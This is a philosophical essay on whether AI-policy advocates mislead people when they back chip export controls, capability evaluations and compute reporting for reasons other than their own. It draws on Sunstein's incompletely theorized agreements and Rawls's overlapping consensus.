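# Incompletely theorized agreements and AI policy: backing a shared policy for different reasons

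## One policy, several reasons: the practice and the charge against it

People who support the same policy on artificial intelligence (AI) often do so for different reasons. Some worry about catastrophic risk, such as advanced AI escaping human control or causing mass death. Others worry about national security, because rival states or hostile groups may use AI against their country. Some mostly want to protect domestic industry or keep surveillance tools away from authoritarian governments. An advocate with one of these concerns will often argue for a bill by appealing to another. Multi-rationale advocacy means giving different audiences different reasons for one policy, or giving reasons other than the advocate's main one.

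Critics say that backing a shared policy for different reasons is misleading. One defense is that citizens who live under the same law seldom share a philosophy. It draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements," in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about the deeper theory, and on the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus," in which people with different moral and religious doctrines endorse one conception of justice. How well this defense works depends a good deal on what advocates ask for and what they say when they ask. Most of the cases involve three policies.

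### Three policies

An export control on AI chips forbids companies to sell certain processors abroad without a government license. Developers need huge numbers of these chips to build the most capable models, so a government that limits the chips also limits who can build the models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the destination and the reason for the control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Officials may presume that they will refuse a license, or they may judge each application separately, as they have done since January 2026 for some chips bound for China. The underlying statute concerns exports that could "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other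 country", which is the main concern of someone worried about the Chinese military. Someone worried about losing control of AI supports the controls because they slow the spread of the means to build dangerous systems.

Evaluations for dangerous abilities test whether a model can, for instance, help an amateur make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or copy itself to other machines. The current federal scheme in the United States, which Mingyan Liu describes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is voluntary and concentrates on hacking. Under an executive order of June 2026, security agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. The government then asks participating developers for access to any model that meets the threshold, for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. A security official wants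 the results to know what an enemy could do with the model. Someone who supports the tests because of catastrophic risk wants to know what the model could do with nobody directing it, and can learn something about that from the same hacking test.

Compute reporting is a duty to tell the government about large training runs, or about the computing clusters that make them possible. ("Compute" means computing power.) The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed such a rule in September 2024. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) sets out the thresholds. Companies would report every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and on fast-networked clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, including their plans for the next six months. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity,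 would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Defense planners could learn from the reports which companies have models that the armed forces might use. People who fear a catastrophe would get some warning before a developer trains a model more powerful than any that exists. The Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the proposal on its first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026), but advocates still routinely call for compute reporting.

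### Policy, rationale and motive

Policy, rationale and motive are easy to confuse when discussing why someone wants a law. The policy is what the law would require, permit or forbid. A rationale is a reason someone offers for the policy, whether or not it is why they support it. A motive is the reason they actually support it. Anyone can read the policy and check the rationale, but motives are harder to determine. A rationale can be good even if the person offering it has a different motive.

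The 2024 reporting proposal illustrates this. The Bureau based it on the Defense Production Act, a statute about whether American industry can supply the national defense. In the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, the Bureau argued that makers of aircraft and missile launchers already use AI models and will need better ones to keep up with foreign competitors. The government must therefore know which companies are building such models, how reliable the models are and how well the companies protect them. But companies would also have to hand over the results of tests for "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", a classic concern of people who think AI may escape human control. The Bureau justified this item on defense grounds too, arguing that officials need to know about dangerous abilities in order to counteract them.

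The officials who drafted the rule may have believed the rule's stated reason, or some of them may have worried about losing control of AI and written down the reason the statute allowed them to give. The published text is compatible with both possibilities. It is not obvious that the difference matters to a company deciding whether to comply, or to a citizen deciding whether the rule is a good one.

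A person can also have more than one motive. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, written by someone who works on the controls, divides their supporters into safety researchers worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and China hawks and protectionists who want to guard American security and business. The writer claims a place between the two groups, because the controls lower existential risk and may also hinder mass surveillance and other human rights abuses. It may be a bit artificial to ask such a person for a single motive, but one can still ask which reason matters most by asking which one the person could give up and still campaign for the bill.

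### Dana and the aide

Suppose Dana works for a small advocacy group in Washington. She backs a bill that would tighten limits on AI chip exports to China, mainly because she thinks AI may escape human control. She meets with an aide to a legislator whose vote the bill needs. Dana knows the aide worries about the Chinese military, and for half an hour she talks only about what its planners could do with better chips and how the bill would hold them back.

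Everything Dana tells the aide is true as far as she knows, and she thinks the military worry is reasonable. But she came because she believes that AI could escape human control. She would still want the bill if China's generals lost all interest in AI, but she would work on something else if she stopped believing that AI could escape control. She doesn't mention this and the aide doesn't ask, so the aide goes back to the office thinking that Dana is one more person worried about the Chinese military.

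Meetings like this one are easy to imagine in chip politics, where the coalition is very wide. In November 2026, senior lawmakers of both parties were pressing for tighter controls (IANS, *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*, 2026). Much of the policy world also argues in terms of security. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht describes AI policy work as drifting toward a national-security perspective, and regrets it. But a drift in what people write is not evidence that they privately believe something else.

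For that, one has to rely on insiders' stories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the race to superhuman AI, tells one in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds about AI. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about AI improving itself and wiping out humanity, in a process that could start within three years. The guests had kept to a security worry to suit an official who already held a larger one. This is one dinner, described by someone who wants people to speak more bluntly and who says he cannot share all the details. It makes it believable that Danas exist, but it doesn't show how many there are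 or how often they misjudge the person they are talking to.

### The charge

The charge against Dana is that she misleads the aide about why she wants the bill. None of her sentences is false, but she chose them knowing what the aide would infer, and the aide now has a false belief about her that she could have corrected in a few words.

Some people in Dana's own movement would put it more harshly. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, who want all progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) to stop, published a post in October 2023 about an argument they kept hearing from colleagues. The colleagues reasoned that a stop would be great but is infeasible, so one should push for what is feasible. They added that people who sound extreme lose their chance to be heard on feasible measures, so one should be tactical about what one says, while never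 stating an outright lie. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention.

The complaint was aimed at people who thought a halt would be the best policy but hid that view behind their support for a milder one. Dana's case is slightly different, because she may want exactly the bill she is asking for and is withholding her reason. The complaint still applies, since in both cases the speaker leaves something out and relies on the listener to assume something false.

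A commenter on the post objected to the word "lying", saying that hiding a belief in this way is misleading and arguably dishonest, but that most people wouldn't call it a lie. The commenter added that it isn't dishonest to campaign for a second choice. Someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, so long as they don't misstate their preference elsewhere. Both points seem right, but neither answers the charge against Dana, which requires only that Dana misleads people. The campaigner for $15 doesn't mislead anyone about why they want it.

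The aide may have reason to care what moves Dana even if her arguments about the military are sound, because aides rely on people as well as arguments. Suppose the bill changes in committee and the aide phones Dana to ask whether the new version is still worth supporting. Her answer will depend on what she thinks the bill is for, and the aide is wrong about that. Her silence about her fear of AI itself also harms people outside the room. Leahy and Alfour complained that, because so many colleagues kept quiet, others kept telling them that they were a minority within their own movement. If every Dana talks only about the military, legislators will underestimate how many of the people lobbying them are afraid of AI itself.

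Soares also has a practical worry that listeners can tell when something is off. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. If its backers really thought everyone might die, why were they asking for annual reports? Soares thinks politicians heard the mild message and concluded that the bill was ordinary industry regulation. A friend of his who had helped draft the bill took the governor's veto to mean that it should have been even milder. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views, so it doesn't show whether Dana's approach works. Even if it does work, the charge that it misleads people would still need an answer.

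Opponents of chip controls make a similar accusation for their own purposes. In January 2025 a vice president of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure". By September the company was calling the same rule the product of "doomer science fiction", in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025). Nvidia was then fighting a proposal by Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, to make chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers before Chinese ones. The New York Times reported in *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China Chip Sales* (2025) that the company, with as much as $50 billion of sales to China at stake over the next year, was portraying the measure as the work of people who think AI could destroy humanity. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment".

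Nothing in that report suggests that Banks meant anything other than what he said, which is partly why the episode is awkward for Dana. Once people know that some supporters of chip controls talk about China while thinking about something else, an opponent can accuse all of them of doing so, including those who really are thinking about China. The hawks also face this accusation in their own right. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that American lawmakers of both parties say "national security" to cover an economic motive, protecting America's place in the world economy.

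### The defense

The defense is that people in a plural society need to agree on laws but not on the reasons for them. Citizens differ about God, about what makes a life go well, and about what AI will be able to do in ten years, and they won't settle these matters before the next vote. If only people with the same reasons could form a coalition, very few coalitions would form, and a bill that many people had good reason to want could fail because their reasons differed. In a legislature, a chip bill passes or fails on the number of votes, and members don't have to give their reasons for voting.

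Dana can say all of this in her defense. The aide had a reason to want the bill before Dana arrived. Dana gave the aide accurate information that bears on that reason and left the aide to judge it. If Dana had talked about AI escaping human control, she would have spent the half hour on a premise that the aide may well reject and doesn't need in order to decide how to vote. Arguing from what the other person cares about can even look like a form of respect.

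But the defense has to establish both that people may cooperate on a policy when they want it for different reasons, and that one of them may present another's reason as the case for it. It is easy to mistake an argument for one of these claims for an argument for both.

People can support a bill for different reasons without hiding those reasons from each other. Imagine that Dana had opened the meeting by saying, "I'm here mostly because I think AI could get out of human control. You're worried about the Chinese military. I think this bill helps with both, and I'd like to talk about yours." She and the aide would still be cooperating for different reasons, and the aide would have no false belief about hers. So someone could hold that the coalition is entirely proper and that what Dana actually did in the meeting was wrong. Anyone defending what she did has to address her silence. Showing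 that a plural society needs laws that people support for different reasons is not enough, because she could have been frank and still helped to pass such a law.

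## How agreement without a shared theory works

Judges who sit together on a case have to decide who wins, and they often disagree about what justice requires. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a set of lectures at Harvard, argued that they cope by agreeing on the result and on a narrow explanation for it, while leaving the fundamental questions alone. He set out the same account in the Harvard Law Review in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), where he also described what people do when they get stuck. If they disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. (Rawls's overlapping consensus mostly looks in the other direction, for agreement on abstract principles among people who disagree about particulars.)

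Sunstein uses "theory" to mean a general account of what is right or good, such as utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. A low-level principle is a more modest justification that doesn't claim to derive from any large theory, and people with different theories can accept it. "Low" and "high" are relative terms, like "big" and "old", and Sunstein says there is no procedure for deciding exactly where a high-level theory begins.

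### What people can agree on

In the most familiar kind of incomplete agreement, people accept a general principle but disagree about particular cases. They agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion, or favor racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators often agree that regulation should be "feasible" or should leave "a margin of safety", and an agency that took no part in the agreement has to work out what those terms mean in practice. Sunstein thinks some of Eastern Europe's new constitutions were possible only because their provisions were this vague.

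People can also agree on a moderately general principle while disagreeing about the theory behind it and how it applies to particular cases. They may accept that government must not discriminate by race without sharing a theory of equality or agreeing on whether a prison may separate inmates by race when tensions are severe.

Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on a particular outcome and a low-level principle that accounts for it. Two people can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that Jones broke it, without having much of a theory of criminal punishment. Some people may have no theory at all. Someone can know that dropped objects fall without knowing why, and Sunstein thinks people often know that slavery is wrong without knowing why.

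A coalition behind an AI bill is usually closest to this last kind, because its members want the same vote on the same text. How close depends largely on how specific the text is. A coalition for "safe AI" has agreed only on an abstraction. One that wants developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release has agreed on a mid-level principle, but its members may still disagree about which abilities count and what should happen when a model fails. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations is much more specific.

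Most statutes mix these. Under the existing export statute, officials must decide which contributions to another country's military potential are "significant". Supporters of a chip bill with similar wording could pass it and then discover, when the first license applications arrive, that they had agreed on little.

### Endangered species and prison sentences

People support laws protecting endangered species for quite different reasons. In Sunstein's example, some think humans have obligations to other species or to nature as such, some want to keep ecosystems stable, and some hope that an obscure species will provide a medicine. Without persuading one another, they can all support the same law and accept a modest reason for it, such as that extinction is a serious loss.

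People who support the same conservation law for different reasons may still have different views about which species to save. For example, chemists might study a beetle thoroughly and find no use for it, and its extinction might leave its ecosystem unchanged. Someone who supported the law out of obligation to nature would still want to save the beetle. Someone who supported it in the hope of finding medicines would no longer have a reason to, except that the law covers beetles.

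This example is closer to AI policy than most of the courtroom cases are. Ecological stability and new medicines are benefits that people can predict and check, so disagreements about them are largely about facts. Disagreements about whether AI could escape human control are also largely factual. Dana and the aide might share a moral philosophy and differ only about what the technology will do. Evidence could change one of their minds, which gives them a reason for discussion that a Kantian judge and a utilitarian judge may not have.

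The other example concerns the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Sunstein takes the story from Justice Stephen Breyer, who served on the Commission. Some people urged the members to follow "just deserts", which meant ranking crimes by severity, but the members disagreed about the ranking. This approach could also have pushed punishments steadily upward, because at each step some member might insist that the crime at hand was worse than one already on the list.

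Other people recommended deterrence, with sentences set at a level worth the cost. But no evidence connected small differences in punishment to differences in crime. Sunstein adds that the seven were very unlikely to agree that deterrence was the only purpose of punishment.

So the Commission gave up on a general theory. It based the guidelines mainly on typical past sentences, which filtered out the extreme ones, and gave modest reasons wherever it departed from past practice. Breyer later said the members "couldn't" work the whole thing out rationally because there were good arguments on opposing sides.

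### What the parties say and what they leave out

In these cases the parties usually share an explanation as well as a result. The commissioners could all truthfully say that the guidelines followed past practice. Sunstein stresses that judges almost always give reasons and can often agree on an opinion. They leave out only the full theory that would account for the opinion.

Dana and the aide could have shared an explanation like this, since both believe that China's developers shouldn't get the best chips. Each also has a further reason for believing it. A judge of the kind Sunstein describes would have stated that modest principle and stopped. Dana went on to present the aide's further reason, the Chinese military, as the case for the bill, a little like someone who loves nature for its own sake but talks to a legislator only about medicines. Her own fear of losing control of AI neither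 rests on that reason nor supports it.

A listener who hears only a modest principle knows that the speaker has not stated the deeper theory behind it, but will normally take a complete reason to be the speaker's own.

The parties in Sunstein's cases also understand that silence about theory doesn't imply agreement on it. When a court reaffirms a precedent in an opinion that never mentions moral philosophy, nobody concludes that the judges are all utilitarians. Lawyers know that an opinion signed by five judges contains only what all five could accept. Breyer told the readers of a law review about the Commission's disagreements. Sunstein gives a similar example from ordinary life, in which people who disagree deeply about the Middle East or pornography sometimes agree not to discuss it much, out of respect for the convictions each knows the other holds.

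The aide doesn't know that Dana is leaving anything out. An experienced aide may assume that all lobbyists select their arguments, which would make the meeting somewhat more like a courtroom, but the aide still wouldn't know that Dana's main reason was missing or what it was. Sunstein's examples all involve mutual understanding, but he doesn't make it a condition of his account. He probably didn't need to, because he was writing about judges.

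### Which arguments an advocate can borrow

Sunstein gives seven arguments for these agreements. He wrote them with judges in mind, and some don't hold for legislatures.

The most obvious argument for agreeing without a shared theory is that people who can't agree on general principles can still reach a decision, and that a society would not be very stable if every disagreement reopened fundamental disputes. The argument requires only that people disagree and have to decide anyway. Legislators do both, so Dana's coalition can use it more or less as it stands.

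Judges have too many cases to work out a complete theory for each, and an aide with a dozen bills to read this week is in much the same position. This argument from limited time applies less well to Dana, who has already worked out her theory and could state it in a sentence.

Sunstein emphasizes mutual respect. He thinks judges shouldn't attack a litigant's deepest commitments, or each other's, when they can decide the case without doing so. In 1994, before the Supreme Court overruled Roe v. Wade, he thought that judges who meant to reaffirm the constitutional right to abortion should try to do so without denying that a fetus is a human being. This gives Dana a reason not to spend the half hour telling the aide that they are naive about AI. It gives her little reason to hide her own view, because saying "I'm mostly worried about losing control of AI" doesn't attack anything the aide believes.

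Another argument for deciding cases on narrow grounds is that the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". Their theory remains respectable, and they may win with it another day. This matters because a court's reasons have authority over later cases. Dana's remarks in a meeting have no such authority, so she can state her theory without disenfranchising anyone. But the argument does apply to what she asks legislators to enact. If a chip law opened by declaring that AI threatens human extinction, a skeptical legislator would have to endorse that forecast to get the controls. If the law simply listed the chips, they could vote for it without endorsing the forecast.

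Sunstein also argues that general theories are too crude. A theory that free speech is entirely about democracy will give bad answers in particular cases, because speech is valuable in other ways too. An advocate could make the same argument about chip controls. They affect military power, trade and surveillance as well as the risk of catastrophe, and someone who considers only one of these will probably draft a worse bill. That is a good reason for Dana to listen to the hawks, but it will not persuade people who think the risk of extinction outweighs everything else, as some in Dana's movement do.

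The argument from moral change does not transfer easily to AI policy. A legal system that adopted a final theory of equality would freeze the law, whereas narrow agreements leave room for new facts. Judges, for example, came to treat sex discrimination as similar to race discrimination, which earlier judges had not. AI policy needs this room at least as much. But courts can revise their views because new cases keep arriving, while a statute can go unchanged for decades. Advocates who want flexibility therefore have to write it into the statute, with an expiry date or a duty to review the thresholds.

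The remaining argument applies only to courts. Judges have to treat most earlier decisions as fixed, whereas a legislature can repeal laws it dislikes. Anyone who wanted the whole law to follow from one theory would have to disregard many of those earlier decisions.

Much of this follows from judges' lack of a democratic mandate. Sunstein thinks the rule of law exists partly to stop officials in certain positions from ruling by their own theories of the good. In democratic politics, he says, there is "no taboo, presumptive or otherwise" on such theories. He cites the Civil War, the New Deal, the women's movement and the environmental movement, in which people changed the Constitution's meaning by arguing from large ideas. A judge who keeps a moral philosophy out of an opinion is fulfilling a duty of the office. Dana holds no such office, so although she may have tactical reasons to keep quiet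 about losing control of AI, she can't say that her role requires it.

### When agreement is not enough

Sunstein acknowledges that an agreement can be bad. Everyone might agree on what a rule against working before age twenty means, but the rule would still be unjust and inefficient. The Sentencing Commission may have built old ignorance, confusion or prejudice into its guidelines. If judges had been punishing one group too harshly, an average of their sentences would preserve some of that harshness.

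The same goes for AI bills. The chip coalition is broad because the controls appeal to people with many different concerns, but its breadth doesn't show whether the controls will hold back the Chinese military or lower the chance of a catastrophe. They might do one or both, or they might only burden exporters.

Sunstein thinks people may sometimes challenge each other's deep commitments, and that disagreeing with someone about fundamentals can even be a sign of profound respect. They may do so when a commitment rests on a demonstrable error of fact or logic, when it denies the basic dignity of human beings, or when they can't resolve a real problem otherwise. He thinks such cases are relatively rare in court.

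They are probably less rare in AI policy, where so much of the disagreement is factual. If the aide dismisses the danger because of a plain mistake about what current models can do, Dana may correct it. If the aide doubts that AI will ever escape control, that is not a demonstrable error, at least not yet, and Sunstein's presumption would let Dana leave the doubt alone. But suppose the aide has to choose between two amendments, and the difference between them matters only if AI can escape control. Then Dana and the aide need to discuss whether it can in order to choose sensibly.

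### Pensions and human rights

Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale, noticed that people agree more easily on what to do than on why before Sunstein did. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) argues that officials rarely rank their values first and then look for the best means. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. Lindblom also made the bolder claim that, since officials can't agree on values, their agreement on a policy is the practical test of whether it is good.

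Lindblom's example was old-age insurance, which Congress kept agreeing to extend. He repeated a suggestion that liberals supported this because they wanted a stronger federal welfare program, while conservatives hoped to weaken union demands for private pensions. He said labor mediators similarly reported that the two sides of a dispute could accept a specific settlement even when they couldn't accept any common standard for judging one.

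This is the kind of coalition Dana wants to join, but Lindblom's test conflicts with Sunstein's warning that an agreement may be bad. Lindblom expected this objection and replied that objectives have no ultimate validity beyond people's agreement on them, so even ranking values first comes down to agreement. That might be reasonable for pensions, where much of the dispute is over what to value, but it's much less plausible for a policy meant to prevent a disaster. Dana especially should not accept agreement as the test of her bill, because whether chip controls make a catastrophe less likely doesn't depend on how many people like them.

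The other precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had asked thinkers from many traditions for their views on human rights. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, wrote the introduction to the resulting volume. He recounted a meeting where someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

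Maritain thought that agreement between people with incompatible worldviews had to rest on shared practical convictions about how to act. In *Man and the State* (1951), he said he was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only one solidly based on truth, but that this did not stop him from agreeing on the rights with people equally certain of their own justifications. He also recognized that rights limit one another, and that people with different ultimate values will rank conflicting rights differently.

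Maritain's story shows that people with opposed philosophies can endorse one text, and it is often used to defend coalitions like Dana's. But everyone at that meeting knew that the others had reasons they weren't giving, and they admitted this openly by agreeing on the condition that nobody ask why. The delegates who drafted the Declaration were open about it too. When Brazil's delegation proposed saying that human beings are created in the image of God, other delegates objected that many of the world's people did not believe this. The final version of the first article mentions neither God nor nature, an omission the delegates had debated. If Dana had told the aide, "Let's not get into why I want this bill," she would have been following Maritain's diplomats, though the aide might have asked an awkward follow-up question.

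### Bargaining over the stated reason

People who support the same law for different reasons often want their own reasons written into it, because a statute's stated purpose can affect how officials and courts apply it. Sunstein observes in a footnote that problems may arise when members of a body have different rationales and all want their own to become part of the law. These include cycling, strategic behavior, and results that depend on the order of events. He calls these issues important but beyond the scope of his discussion.

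An example shows what he set aside. Suppose three legislators support a chip bill and disagree only about its opening statement of purpose. The statement could name the Chinese military or the loss of control of AI, or they could leave it out.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hawk | Military | No statement | Loss of control |
| The one who fears AI itself | Loss of control | Military | No statement |
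| The one who worries about trade | No statement | Loss of control | Military |

Two of the three prefer the military statement to no statement, two prefer no statement to the one about loss of control, and two prefer the loss-of-control statement to the military one. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else, which is called "cycling". The result depends on who sets the order of the votes. If they first choose between the military statement and no statement, the military statement wins, but it then loses to the loss-of-control statement, which is the hawk's last choice.

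The hawk can prevent this, and get a result they prefer, by voting insincerely against the rationale they believe in. If the hawk votes for having no statement in the first round, that option wins both rounds.

The bill's content hasn't changed, and all three legislators still want it, but they now have reasons to misrepresent which rationale they favor. Multi-rationale advocacy can involve similar choices, since the advocate picks which reasons to state in order to influence the outcome. Sunstein's account explains why people with different reasons can agree, but not what they owe each other when they use those reasons as bargaining tools, so Dana's defenders can't use it to answer that question.

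### Dworkin's objection

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that Sunstein was asking judges to avoid theory when they can't. In a lecture published as *In Praise of Theory* (1997), Dworkin argued that to say what the law requires is to claim that certain principles justify it. Usually nobody questions those principles. But any of them may be challenged, and the judge then has to defend it by appealing to something more general. Dworkin called this "justificatory ascent", and a judge can't know in advance how far it will have to go in a given case.

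Dworkin was especially doubtful about analogy, which Sunstein regards as a main way of reaching agreement without theory. Dworkin said that analogy without theory is blind. In one of Sunstein's examples, a judge reasons that because an employer may not fire a worker for doing jury duty, an employer may not fire a worker for refusing to commit perjury. The cases are alike in some ways and different in others. To say that the similarities are the ones that matter, the judge needs a principle, perhaps that employers can't require their workers to break the law, and a theory to justify choosing that principle over another.

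Sunstein (1997) responded in the same journal with *From Theory to Practice*. His lectures had already conceded part of the point. In them, he accepts that nobody can reason from one case to another without some abstraction, and that low-level principles and deep theories differ only in degree. He also allows that judges must sometimes be more ambitious, either because they can't resolve a case otherwise or because the argument for a theory is so strong that judges of many views should accept it. He advises judges to start at the lowest level of abstraction they can and move up only when necessary.

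Put this way, the two positions are closer than they first appear, but they still differ on how far to trust judges with theory. Sunstein thinks that busy judges who disagree with each other are unlikely to find the right theory of equality, and may apply it badly if they do, because courts lack the means to carry out large reforms. Dworkin can reply that a judge who needs a theory and declines to look for one will rely on an unexamined one. Sunstein seems right that most cases don't require a theory, but Dworkin also seems right that nobody can rule out that the next one will.

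The next case a coalition faces is usually an amendment. When the aide phones about the revised chip bill, "it keeps the best chips out of China" may no longer be enough to decide whether to support it, because both versions do that to some degree. Under Sunstein's rule, Dana should now turn to her more general reasons, which she left out of the meeting.

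## Overlapping consensus and whether an agreement lasts

A chip law does little unless governments enforce it for years, and Congress can weaken or repeal it at any time. So it matters whether the people who passed it will keep supporting it. Sunstein mostly explains how people who disagree manage to decide something, while Rawls was more concerned with whether they would stick to it. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy whose citizens disagree about religion and morality could stay stable from one generation to the next. He thought that an agreement based only on people's interests would last only as long as those interests coincided. He believed a more lasting agreement required citizens to agree on principles of justice and each to have moral reasons for accepting them.

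### What people agree on, and why

Rawls's citizens agree on a "political conception of justice", a set of principles for judging a society's main political, social and economic institutions. His own theory, "justice as fairness", is one example. It derives principles of justice from the idea that society is a fair system of cooperation among free and equal citizens.

A comprehensive doctrine is a much wider view about what matters in life, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. Rawls didn't want the political conception to depend on any such doctrine. Even the liberalism of Kant or John Stuart Mill was too broad for him, because it includes ideals of autonomy or individuality that many citizens don't share. He proposed starting instead from ideas already familiar in a democratic culture.

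The parties to an overlapping consensus are citizens with conflicting doctrines, each likely to keep attracting followers for generations. Rawls thought that people in free societies would go on reaching different conclusions about religion and morality, and that only an oppressive state could keep everyone committed to one doctrine.

Rawls illustrated overlapping consensus with three views. A religious believer accepts the political conception because their faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill accepts it because it follows from their moral philosophy. A third person doesn't derive it from any wider doctrine, but thinks the political values it expresses normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. He compared the shared principles to theorems people can reach from different premises.

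These citizens also share a public justification for the constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* describes Rawls's view as one in which citizens first reason on shared terms toward a political conception, and then each works out how it fits with their own doctrine. (Several writers, including Jürgen Habermas, have found a tension between these two steps.) So the believer and the Kantian can explain to each other why the constitution is just without mentioning God or Kant.

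Rawls also said that agreement on principles is worthless unless people agree on how to assess evidence when they apply them. He wanted citizens to rely on common sense and uncontroversial scientific findings. This requirement is hard to meet in AI policy, where people who agree that governments should prevent mass death can disagree completely about what counts as evidence that AI might cause it.

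In Rawls's account, unlike Sunstein's, people agree on principles of justice but still disagree about particular laws. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, says that a law can bind citizens who think it is not the most reasonable one, provided that officials and citizens have argued and voted on grounds that others could reasonably accept. Two people in an overlapping consensus can therefore vote on opposite sides of a chip bill, and people who vote for the same bill may have no such consensus.

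### Why Rawls expected it to survive a change of power

Rawls contrasts an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, which he usually illustrates with a treaty between two states with opposed interests. The negotiators try to write terms that neither state would gain by breaking. Each state keeps the treaty because this serves its interests, including its interest in being known for keeping treaties. But each is ready to pursue its own goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

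Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants were in a similar position. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. They might tolerate each other while neither could win, but whichever side became dominant would stop tolerating the other.

Rawls tests an agreement by imagining that one party becomes dominant and asking whether it would still keep to the agreement. His religious believer would, because the faith teaches toleration no matter how many believers sit in parliament. The Kantian would too. Both accept the principles for their own sake, so they don't need a strong opponent to hold them to the agreement.

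Rawls says that this stability lasts so long as people continue to affirm their existing views. If the believer's church decided that heresy was intolerable, the consensus would lose a member. *Political Stability and the Need for Moral Affirmation* goes further and argues that an overlapping consensus can't secure the stable moral support that Rawls needs.

Rawls was unsure about utilitarians, though he hoped that some version of utilitarianism could support the political conception, at least indirectly. Utilitarians have moral reasons for supporting basic liberties, but those reasons depend on how the liberties affect total or average welfare. If restricting some people's liberty would raise that welfare, a utilitarian might have to favor the restriction. Rawls's hesitation shows that whether someone is a reliable party to an agreement depends both on having a moral reason for it and on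 whether they value what they agreed on for itself or as a means to something else.

### Does a coalition for an AI bill qualify?

A chip bill is the wrong kind of object for an overlapping consensus, because it regulates the sale of certain processors and nobody could use it to judge whether a society's main institutions are just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls required public justification only for constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, whereas the philosophers Jonathan Quong and Gerald Gaus apply the requirement to individual laws. Dana's defenders could say Rawls drew the boundary too narrowly and take the wider view, but that would give them a standard for when a law is legitimate, not Rawls's argument about stability. That argument applies only to something people can value for its own sake, and hardly anyone values a list of restricted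 processors that way.

The bill's supporters come closer to an overlapping consensus in their reasons for backing it, some of which are moral. Dana wants to prevent mass death, which is clearly a moral reason. Someone who wants to keep surveillance tools away from an authoritarian government also has a moral reason, and so may a hawk who wants to protect fellow citizens from attack. A company that supports the controls because they hurt a competitor does not have a moral reason. Most real coalitions probably include people with each kind of reason, and some people have both.

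The coalition does badly on stability. Suppose people who fear losing control of AI won the presidency and both houses of Congress. They would probably want strict limits on American developers as well, and if China offered a treaty restricting large training runs in both countries, they might give up some chip controls to get it. With the same power, the hawks would keep the chip controls and might scrap any rule that slowed down American companies. Neither group would be betraying its principles, because both supported the bill as a means and would have better means once they had more power.

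The coalition could also break up without any change in power, since Dana would stop supporting the bill if she no longer believed that AI could escape human control. That belief is a forecast about technology, which she should revise as new data comes in. Rawls could largely set this problem aside because he was writing about religions and moral philosophies, which people don't usually give up because of new data.

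So the chip coalition is closer to a modus vivendi, though a fairly friendly one. Its members want the same thing at the moment, some of them for moral reasons, and they aren't waiting for a chance to attack each other.

For a coalition on AI to be an overlapping consensus, its members would have to agree on something more like a principle of justice. One candidate is that no company or government may expose the public to a serious risk of mass death without answering to the public for it. A hawk, a human rights campaigner and Dana could each accept this on moral grounds. Each would also have to keep to it when it was inconvenient, so the hawk would have to apply it to the Pentagon, and Dana to a safety-minded developer she trusted. They would also need to agree on how to tell when a risk was serious. I doubt any existing coalition meets these conditions, but they aren't absurd.

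Even if one did, its members could all accept the principle and still disagree about whether export controls reduce the risk, and so about whether to vote for the chip bill. Agreement on something closer to what Rawls had in mind settles fewer of the questions an advocate needs to settle this year.

It may not matter much that the coalition falls short of Rawls's standard. Rawls wanted constitutions to last for generations, but a chip bill may need to last only until the chips it lists are obsolete. Rawls also had to defend his theory against the suspicion that it was "political" in the wrong way. In *The Domain of the Political and Overlapping Consensus*, he denied that a conception of justice is merely something a dominant group tailors to get the results it favors. A chip bill needs no such defense, because drafting bills to attract votes is normal.

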